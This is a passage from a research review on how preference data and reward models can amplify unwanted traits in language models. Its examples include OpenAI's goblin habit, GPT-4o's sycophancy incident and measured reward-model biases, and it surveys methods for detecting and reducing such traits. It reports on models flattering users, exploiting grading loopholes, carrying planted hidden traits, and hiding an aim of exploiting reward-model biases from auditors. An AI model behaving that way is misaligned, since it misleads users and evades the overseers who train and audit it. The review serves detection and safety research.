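SALVE named the right animal in 18 of the 20 descriptions it recovered from number lists written by teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An older method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words got 17 right, while five other prompt-search methods, and variants of two of them, got none. SALVE also found the animal in data that had barely changed the student trained on it. When Hu and colleagues then made small changes to the training, such as adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, Llama models that had shown little effect began to pick up the teacher's preference. A dataset that has no effect under one training recipe may therefore have one under another.

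For preference data, they ran SALVE on the sycophancy and misalignment selections described earlier, three times for each of the five students. An AI auditor read each recovered description and made five guesses about how the model's behaviour might have changed, and another AI model checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost all the students, at least one of the three runs produced a description from which the auditor usually guessed the trait. As a control, they ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs, and the auditor almost never guessed the trait from those descriptions.

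The descriptions are rough. One from the sycophancy data began with a promise to give only compliments but later included a complaint about carbs, and one from Qwen switched to Chinese partway through. A developer who didn't know the answer would also have to decide which of several descriptions to believe, and which parts of it the model had made up. The test was also fairly lenient, because it allowed five guesses and required only one good run out of three.

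A single description may capture only a dataset's most obvious effect, and Hu and colleagues tested only data built to contain a hidden trait. They suggest trying the method on hidden effects in ordinary data, such as the sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference pairs.

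## Observations of ordinary models and released products

Researchers deliberately created most of the effects described so far by planting a trait, poisoning the data or choosing which pairs to train on. The sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data was an exception. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the alignment tampering they demonstrated emerges in standard training.

To show that alignment tampering happens in ordinary models, researchers would need to find an unwanted trait that was more common in a model's better answers, show that the preference data or the reward favoured those answers, and show that training then made the trait more common. OpenAI's accounts of two problems in ChatGPT each provide part of this evidence. Researchers have also measured biases in public reward models that nobody had planted there.

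### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the habit the company's models had of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. The company first saw it clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

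The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

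The system prompt explained some of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was involved too. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing the creature words. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the differences in score were.

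This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. That is plausible, but something else in training that encouraged goblins regardless of prompt would also have produced similar increases. A training run without the Nerdy reward could have ruled this out, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

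OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of the model's answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more common. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

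OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from the reused answers, from the same reward signal, or from both.

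*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881 per cent with the Nerdy personality and fell by 3 per cent with the default one. Neither figure appears in the text of OpenAI's account. If they are right, the habit had barely spread to ordinary conversations by GPT-5.4, and most of the spread that users could see came with GPT-5.5.

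An experiment with small models helps explain when such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one system prompt and counted the mentions under others. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly did not. The team repeated this with sycophancy, reward hacking and short reasoning, using 15 training prompts and two models, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models in all.

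Before each fine-tuning run, researchers measured how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The larger this shift, the more the new habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Habits also spread more widely if the model had already been fine-tuned on something else without a system prompt. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a developer can't assume that a reward given under one prompt will affect behaviour only under that prompt. However, the models in this experiment learned from written examples, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward would create the habit.

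### Comparison with the tampering policy

The goblin habit resembles the keyword experiment in several ways, but the evidence for it is much thinner.

| | Tampering policy | Goblin habit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trait came from | researchers trained it in | unknown |
| What the judge or reward was meant to favour | helpful and harmless answers | a playful style |
| Who wrote the answers | the model being trained | the model being trained |
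| Evidence that the trait went with success | won 99.7% of mixed pairs | tended to score higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| Spread | from about a fifth of answers to all of them | similar proportional rise with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| How it entered later training data | through preference pairs | through fine-tuning examples |

The most important difference is what the reward was for. The keyword only happened to accompany good answers, since mentioning AI doesn't make an answer helpful. A goblin metaphor is playful, so a reward for playfulness could reasonably favour it. The problem was that the model used the same joke too often and in the wrong places, which can't be detected by scoring a single answer.

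OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors. Its comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or other playful features of the answers that tended to contain them. This distinction matters because, in the keyword experiment, all four external reward models scored the policy's biased answers higher even though they penalised the keyword itself. OpenAI's account doesn't include a matched-pair test, which would have helped to separate the two explanations by scoring the same answer with and without the goblin reference.

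The account also doesn't establish that preference data caused the habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether it fitted the Nerdy reward to preference pairs or used an AI judge with written instructions. It mentions preference data only as one place where the model's answers might be reused, and the feedback loop it describes runs through supervised fine-tuning. The habit therefore doesn't clearly meet Hahm and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to influence its preference dataset.

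The case shows that an accidental habit can grow across several generations of a widely used product before its developer finds the cause. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to mention goblins, and a word count can't show whether a model intended anything.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did more harm than the goblins, and its training used users' votes. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

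OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

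An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose that the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the reward from votes scores it two points above. If votes have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward has the remaining $1-w$, the flattering answer's lead is

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1$$

With a weight of 20 per cent on votes, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but with 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training would then push the model towards the flattering answer, although neither reward had changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

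This case had both weaknesses that Hahm and colleagues identify, but it may not be alignment tampering in their sense. If users voted for flattery because they enjoyed it, the bias came from the voters. If flattering answers also tended to be better in other ways, the model's own mix of answers was partly responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these happened, and it doesn't include results from training the model without the votes. The votes therefore probably contributed, but they haven't been shown to be the only cause.

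OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations did not track sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. Staff who tried the model by hand had not been asked to look for sycophancy, though some said its behaviour felt slightly off. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI decided to release it based on that trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

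The trial was a poor check on the training because its measures included the same kind of votes that the training used. A model that had learned to win votes would probably do well in the trial whether or not it had become more useful. Hahm and colleagues' win rate had the same weakness, since it rose together with the share of answers that mentioned AI.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates. The company did not say it would stop training on votes. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the openness but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

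### What ordinary reward models favour

Outsiders can test public reward models, though they can't inspect the rewards behind ChatGPT. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five traits at a time: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Four public reward models scored 100 pairs of answers for each trait, and three people judged each pair.

The researchers then calculated how strongly having more of a trait correlated with winning. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model tended to favour traits that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

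All four models were trained on the same preference data, in which annotators slightly favoured jargon. On the rewritten pairs, where little but the jargon changed, people liked jargon less than those labels suggested. This may be because jargon tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons, such as those by a writer who knows the subject. The reward model would then have learned to reward the jargon as well.

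That would match what happened with the "AI" keyword, but the evidence is only correlational. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that a trait may also be easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers. Further training on pairs that penalised jargon reduced the models' bias towards it, so preference data can change the bias, though it may not have caused it.

The three commercial models tested as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A written instruction may not be enough to correct this bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each behaviour on a list its own weight. The researchers fitted it to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which judged answers according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages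 sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

Newer reward models are better in some respects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. For each model, they selected multiple-choice questions it got right without a suggestion from the user, then added one. An unbiased reward model would still get every question right, whatever the user suggested.

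| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best of the five abandoned a correct answer nearly a quarter of the time. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt.

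Developers have tried to remove models' bias towards longer answers and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school maths problems, padded them from about 170 words to nearly 480, and compared them with incorrect answers of ordinary length. Padding made DeBERTa much more likely to choose the correct answer. It made several newer models, whose makers had selected their training data to avoid rewarding length, less likely to do so, because they had learned to penalise length so strongly that they sometimes preferred a wrong answer.

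The reward models' scores also depended slightly on which language model an answer sounded like. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer, relative to the other models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and language model. A policy could therefore gain or lose reward through its habitual phrasing. Some of the correlation may reflect answer quality, which also differs between models.

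Reward models can inherit biases from the language models they are built on, as well as from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten public reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words to do with agency (roughly, ambition and getting things done), while those built on Gemma favoured words to do with communion (warmth and getting along). The difference remained when the preference data and training were identical. It was already present in the word probabilities of the original language models, so cleaning the preference data would not have removed it.

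### Truthfulness and political lean

Hahm and colleagues cite *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) as a sign that a desirable quality can be tied to an unrelated trait in ordinary data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets, covering scientific facts, facts about named people and things, common misconceptions and very obvious truths.

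The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average reward, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured the left-leaning statements. This preference was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation both groups of reward models favoured the right-leaning statements.

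Fulay and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the left lean. The first was political content in the datasets. It made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed it. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, which they checked by training a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. A shared style could explain the result on one dataset but not on the other three.

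The cause remains unknown. All 12 reward models started from Pythia, so they may have inherited the lean in the way Christian describes. Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a model may learn during its initial training which issues are political. Their study shows that reward models trained to favour truth can lean politically. They did not use the reward models to train a chatbot, so the study does not show that optimising the reward would make a model's answers more partisan.

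### Training on a model's own selected answers

OpenAI's goblins seem to have spread partly through reused answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested how training a model on its own selected answers affects faults it already has. The training methods resembled those in common use, but the researchers had planted the faults, so the experiment is only partly about ordinary models.

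Researchers gave open models one of four faults. Some models confirmed users' wrong answers to maths problems, and others exploited loopholes in how a task was graded. A third group learned to give risky financial advice, which can lead to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The rest learned to rely on an irrelevant word when judging restaurant reviews. Each model then answered new prompts. The researchers used one of five methods to select, filter or revise its answers, for example by keeping the answer the model was most confident in, and then fine-tuned the model on the results.

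In one variation, the model wrote a single answer to each prompt and trained on it without selection. In a second, a public reward model chose the best of several answers. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Five selection or revision methods | No selection | Chosen by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
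| Exploiting loopholes | −9.1 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Relying on an irrelevant word | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |

Sycophancy was the only fault that tended to get worse with selection but not in training without it. When the reward model chose the answers, sycophancy increased slightly in 18 of 20 runs. That reward model, the Skywork model based on Llama 8B, sided with mistaken users on 30.8 per cent of questions in Fein and colleagues' test.

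Selection may not be the whole explanation. In the cases that Africa and Mani examined, higher-scoring answers were mostly about as likely to be faulty as lower-scoring ones, so the covariance between trait and score was too small to explain the larger changes. They attribute most of the effect to training on the model's own answers, whether or not those answers were selected. The comparison for sycophancy is also imperfect, because the version without selection used the model's most likely answer, while most of the others sampled answers at random.

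Sycophancy may survive because it is consistent. Sycophantic answers followed much the same pattern of praise and agreement each time, whereas attempts to exploit loopholes varied widely and were easier to disrupt.

The results depended heavily on the model. Across the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only learned to predict text, but barely changed (−0.2 points) in the version that had already had instruction training and preference-tuning. A large effect is therefore less likely in a finished chatbot. With 70 billion parameters, exploiting loopholes became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, which is the opposite of what a developer would have expected after trying the method only on smaller models.

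## Tests of ways to detect tampering

OpenAI traced the goblin habit only because a safety researcher happened to notice the word. Hahm and colleagues tried to detect alignment tampering without knowing which trait to look for. Their test relies on the tampering policy answering some prompts in two distinct styles, one of which earns much higher rewards.

### Clusters in a policy's answers

For each prompt in the test, the policy generates 512 answers and the reward model scores them. Qwen2.5-7B then turns each answer into a list of 3,584 numbers, which are the activity in its last layer at the answer's final token (a word or part of a word). Similar answers tend to produce similar lists.

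The researchers split the answers into a high-reward half and a low-reward half. Using 256 of the answers, they look for the line along which the two halves differ most, relative to the spread within each half. This technique is called linear discriminant analysis, and its solution is

$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{high}}$ and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ are the average lists for the two halves and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within them. Multiplying an answer's list by $w$, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives its position on the line.

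With 3,584 numbers per answer and only 256 answers, some line will almost always separate the halves perfectly, even if the answers were split at random. The researchers therefore test on the other 256 answers. The positions of these answers along the line should form two clusters if the policy writes two kinds of answer with different rewards, and one cluster if it doesn't.

The dip test decides between these possibilities. It measures how far the positions are from the nearest distribution with a single peak:

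$$D = \min_{G}\, \max_{t}\, \big|F(t) - G(t)\big|$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of answers at or below position $t$, and $G$ can be any single-peaked distribution. The researchers flag the prompt if a single-peaked distribution would produce a $D$ this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

They tried this on 200 prompts, which took over 100,000 answers per model. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering policy and two for a baseline model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, about what chance would produce at that threshold. The test therefore worked well for detecting that something was odd about the model, though they tried it on only one tampering policy and one baseline.

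### How many of the flags were right

The test was much worse at identifying which prompts contained the trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger looked more clustered than a random prompt without it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test flagged 56 per cent of the prompts with the trigger (its recall), and 44 per cent of the prompts it flagged had the trigger (its precision).

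The paper also reports a false positive rate of 56 per cent, which doesn't fit these figures. A precision of 0.44 means that about 22 of the 50 flags were correct, and a recall of 0.56 then implies about 39 triggered prompts. That agrees with the 20 per cent of HH-RLHF prompts that contain "can you". The rest follows by subtraction:

| | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
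| Flagged | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 133 | 150 |
| Total | 39 | 161 | 200 |

The paper's false positive rate of 56 per cent is the share of flags that were wrong (28 out of 50), which is usually called the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is normally the share of untriggered prompts that a test flags, which here is 28 out of 161, or about 17 per cent.

Some of those 28 flags may be correct. The tampering policy also mentioned AI in 11.8 per cent of its answers to prompts without the trigger, or about 60 in every 512, so some of these prompts could have produced two real clusters. Other flags were clearly false alarms, because the positions had more than one peak even though none of the 512 answers mentioned AI.

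Hahm and colleagues think this happens because a reward model also separates good answers from bad ones when neither has the bias. Splitting answers by reward will then find any sharp difference in quality. For example, a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies could easily produce two clusters with different rewards. The baseline rarely triggered the test, so the tampering policy's unbiased answers probably varied in quality more than an ordinary model's do.

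The trigger, "can you", was also the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, with 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27 and "in the" had 26. A developer who didn't already know the trigger would have had no reason to choose it from that list. Comparing flagged prompts with the others would work better, because "can you" appears in 44 per cent of flagged prompts and only 11 per cent of the rest, based on the table above.

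Many biases would be harder to find. Flattery and length are matters of degree, so answers may spread along the line without forming clusters. A trait that appears in 1 per cent of answers would show up in only two or three of the 256 test answers, too few to form a second peak. If a bias has no trigger, clusters might appear on nearly every prompt, which would make the model easy to flag, but comparing prompts would not reveal the cause. A developer would also have to run the test before tuning, because only one kind of answer is left once tuning has pushed the bias rate to 100 per cent.

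### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

If developers already suspect a trait, they can run a matched-pair test on the reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias as the average difference in score between the versions with and without the trait:

$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\,r(x,\,y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x,\,y_i^{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

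The averages are over prompts $x$ and over several pairs $i$ for each prompt. A trait counts as a bias if $\Delta_A$ is positive and a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without the trait more than half the time. The second condition is needed because a reward model should favour some traits, such as accuracy.

Changing only one thing about an answer is hard. Adding a list may also make the answer longer or clearer, and the score then reflects all of these changes. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits, and they use models from three companies so that the way one model edits is less likely to explain the result.

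The choice of prompts can also hide a bias. One test used Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Across 512 varied prompts, adding a list to a response changed the score by 0.02 points on average, well within the margin of error. On requests for how-to guides, it added 2.30 points. A developer who tested only the varied prompts would have concluded that the reward model was neutral about lists.

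Even a perfect matched-pair test can't rule out amplification. The four external reward models passed such tests for the keyword "AI" but still made it more common. Matching removes any difference in quality between the policy's answers with the trait and those without it, so the tests miss amplification caused by that difference.

To measure the whole gap in score, a developer can sample the policy's own answers, mark which ones have the trait, and compare their scores with those of the rest. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without creature words was a test of this kind. The developer should make the comparison separately for each prompt. Hahm and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts, so part of their gap could come from prompts that had both a larger share of biased answers and higher scores. If the developer plans to optimise strongly, the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ are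 a better guide than the average scores, because a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

The policy's own answers reveal whether tuning is likely to strengthen the trait, and matched pairs help to explain why:

| Matched pairs | Policy's own answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| trait scores higher | trait scores higher | the reward is biased, and the trait may also come with better answers |
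| trait scores no higher | trait scores higher | the trait comes with better answers |
| trait scores higher | trait scores no higher | the reward is biased, but the trait comes with worse answers |
| trait scores no higher | trait scores no higher | weak tuning should not strengthen the trait |

The third case can still cause problems later. In the biased-judge experiments, self-praise was initially associated with worse answers, but the policy eventually learned to praise itself to get the bonus.

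Both tests need a named trait, as do many methods for correcting reward models. For instance, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with five traits (length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text), and it's unclear whether the method works on others.

### Searching for biases in reward models

Wang and colleagues automated the search for possible biases. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests traits that the high-scoring ones share. Its instructions don't mention bias, so that it won't just list well-known biases. The researchers then use matched pairs to measure how the reward model and Claude respond to each trait. The most promising suggestions go back to a language model, which writes variations on them for another round. The search needs only the reward model's scores, so outsiders can run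 it on any reward model they can query.

The researchers ran it on Skywork-V2-8B with 20 topics. Seventeen suspected biases, from seven of the topics, passed the first checks, and 10 of them also appeared on new prompts. One was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for the model's political opinions. Another was a preference for unsourced quotations attributed to a named official in answers about events that never happened. In a follow-up test, adding plausible false details to such answers raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Hahm and colleagues had used the same reward model as one of their four unbiased ones, which was reasonable only with respect to bias about the word "AI".

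The search depends partly on luck. It found the triple spaces because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error. The language model suggested typing errors as a trait, then doubled words, but both lowered the reward model's score. The next variation, extra spaces, raised it. The results also depend on Claude's judgement. One of the 10 confirmed biases was recommending a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

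He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

Across three reward models, only 38 to 48 per cent of the trained model's explanations passed both checks. The pass rate was 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without special training, and 19 to 23 per cent for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of traits. The rewriting may have caused some failures, but a plausible explanation of a score is still more likely to fail this test than pass it.

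He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to find six possible biases in one reward model. These included padding, repeating the user's details back to them, and adding precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty. The last is a fault only if the estimates are unjustified, and the reward model's score doesn't show whether they are.

### Searching the preference data

A developer can also look for unwanted traits in preference data before training a reward model on it. To find traits in such data, Movva and colleagues first turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted one list from the other and passed the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something a person can name.

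The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair of answers. A language model describes each feature from five pairs where that feature is strong, and another checks the description against 300 new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred.

The first part of this process doesn't need any labels, so a developer can find out how the answers differ before paying anyone to compare them. For example, the developer might notice that in half the pairs, only one answer mentions AI.

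The features captured about two thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same labels. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the features scored 0.672 at predicting preferences and a reward model scored 0.766. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60 per cent of their reasons matched an active feature, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. An older method asks a language model to suggest principles from individual pairs. Of the 50 features it produced, 28 reliably predicted the labels, compared with 43 for the autoencoder.

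The older method also missed the largest effect in the Chatbot Arena data. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answer that won instead was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabelled data got 46.2 per cent of safety questions right, up from 8.9 per cent. Guessing would get 25 per cent.

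On average, the method produced reliable descriptions for only about 20 of the 32 features. The lists of numbers probably don't record whether an answer is right, so the method is poorly suited to factual questions. The input also doesn't include the prompt, so the features alone can't connect a trait to a trigger phrase.

The effects are also only correlations. Annotators of the Community Alignment data seemed to dislike any emphasis on sustainability, even though three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Relying on correlations is partly an advantage for detecting alignment tampering, because it reveals traits that win because they come with better answers. A matched-pair test would miss these traits. The keyword "AI" would have been hard to overlook, but Movva and colleagues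 did not try their method on data with a planted bias.

Methods that describe the visible differences between answers won't find a trait that isn't visible in them, such as the sycophancy that students learned from OLMo 3's neutral-looking pairs. SALVE is meant to recover such hidden traits.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language models and reward models. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what preference-tuning changes. They kept the weights of two Gemma 2 models fixed and trained a small add-on that could only turn an autoencoder's features up or down. Many of those features have descriptions, so the researchers could see which ones the tuning had used.

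After training on UltraFeedback pairs, the share of active features related to style, such as lists and punctuation, rose by 155 per cent in the smaller model and 256 per cent in the larger one. The share related to ethics, safety and honesty fell by 44 and 54 per cent. Turning off the changes to style features in the smaller model raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while turning off those to the ethics, safety and honesty features raised it only to 2.63. The add-on therefore seems to have learned mostly about presentation from the preference pairs.

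Ordinary tuning may not work the same way as the add-on. With the add-on, the larger model's score on a school maths test fell from 76 per cent to zero, whereas a version with ordinary tuning scored 78 per cent. The two kinds of tuning must have changed the model in quite different ways, so the add-on may not reliably show what ordinary tuning rewards.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses features inside a reward model to recognise inputs that reverse its preference without changing the meaning of the answers. These inputs include paraphrases, added phrases such as a claim that the answer is safe, and a backdoor trigger. A small classifier could distinguish them from normal inputs by their sparse features, but the difference barely showed in the raw activity. This may matter for the clustering test, which used raw activity. But the classifier learns from labelled examples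 of altered inputs, so someone must already know what kind of alteration to expect.

An experiment reported on Anthropic's alignment research blog used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit reward models' biases. Simple methods that examined only the model's answers failed to uncover this aim. A sparse feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, but the researchers weren't sure that an auditor who found this feature would have worked out what the model was doing.

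### Auditing annotators' working conditions

An unwanted preference may also come from the people who label the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for one possible cause, long or distressing work. It hypothesises that raters under strain start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose that strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those cases. The overall preference for that answer then rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and collecting more labels does not remove the shift. This is a lead of only 0.12 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, but with β = 0.1, ideal tuning would raise a trait with that advantage from 20 to 45 per cent of answers.

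A shift of this size would be hard to notice. With 1,000 independent raters giving one label each, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a three-point shift is barely detectable. Raters who share an employer and a workload are not independent. If they work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between judgements within a group is $\rho$, the labels contain as much information as this many independent ones:

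$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent labels, and the standard error rises to about 7 points. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters.

The proposed audit would instead look for changes in labels over time. It would compare labels from early and late in a working session, check whether preferences shift after a run of distressing prompts, and look for sudden jumps when the instructions or the supplier's policies change. If the labels were stable after allowing for the topic and the model version, that would count against the hypothesis.

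This audit is still a plan and has no results. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the paper offers no direct evidence that strain affects preference labels. Public datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and they usually lack records of breaks, workload or earlier tasks. The audit alone also wouldn't catch alignment tampering, which can happen even when every rater is rested and careful.

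### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Needs a suspected trait? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering test | no | many answers per prompt, reward scores, a model's internal activity |
| Matched pairs | yes | reward scores, a model to rewrite answers |
| Comparison of the policy's own answers | yes | the policy's answers, reward scores |
| Automated search (Wang and colleagues) | no | reward scores, sampled answers, a judge |
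| Trained explainer (He and colleagues) | no | reward scores, pairs of answers, training for the explainer |
| Features of preference data (Movva and colleagues) | no | the raw pairs, and labels for the last step |
| Add-on that adjusts features (Ferrao and colleagues) | no | the policy's weights, an autoencoder, preference pairs |
| Classifier for altered inputs | a known type of alteration | the reward model's weights, an autoencoder, labelled examples |
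| Rater audit | a suspected working condition | labels with times, and ideally rater identities and work histories |

Outsiders can run several of these methods on public models and datasets, but not on the private rewards and preference data behind a commercial chatbot. A developer has access to everything in the last column and could combine the methods. It could first search the preference pairs for traits that are more common in the preferred answers, then measure the reward for each trait on the policy's own answers. The search would be the weak point, because the second step would not measure any trait the search had missed.

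## Tests of ways to prevent or reduce it

Hahm and colleagues tried four existing remedies on the tampering policy. Three were kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking, and the fourth was repeated rounds of RLHF on new comparisons. None stopped the bias without also limiting the improvement in quality.

### Reward models designed to resist shortcuts

The first, InfoRM, passes each answer through a compressed internal representation, $z$, and trains the reward model to maximise

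$$I(z;\,\text{label}) \;-\; \gamma\, I(z;\,\text{answer})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training favours compression. Compression should remove details of an answer that don't help predict the label. But in the tampered data, the keyword predicts the label almost perfectly whenever only one of the two answers contains it, so the training objective favours keeping it.

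WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point with different settings, then averages their weights. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but it can't remove errors they share, and all of them learned from the same tampered labels.

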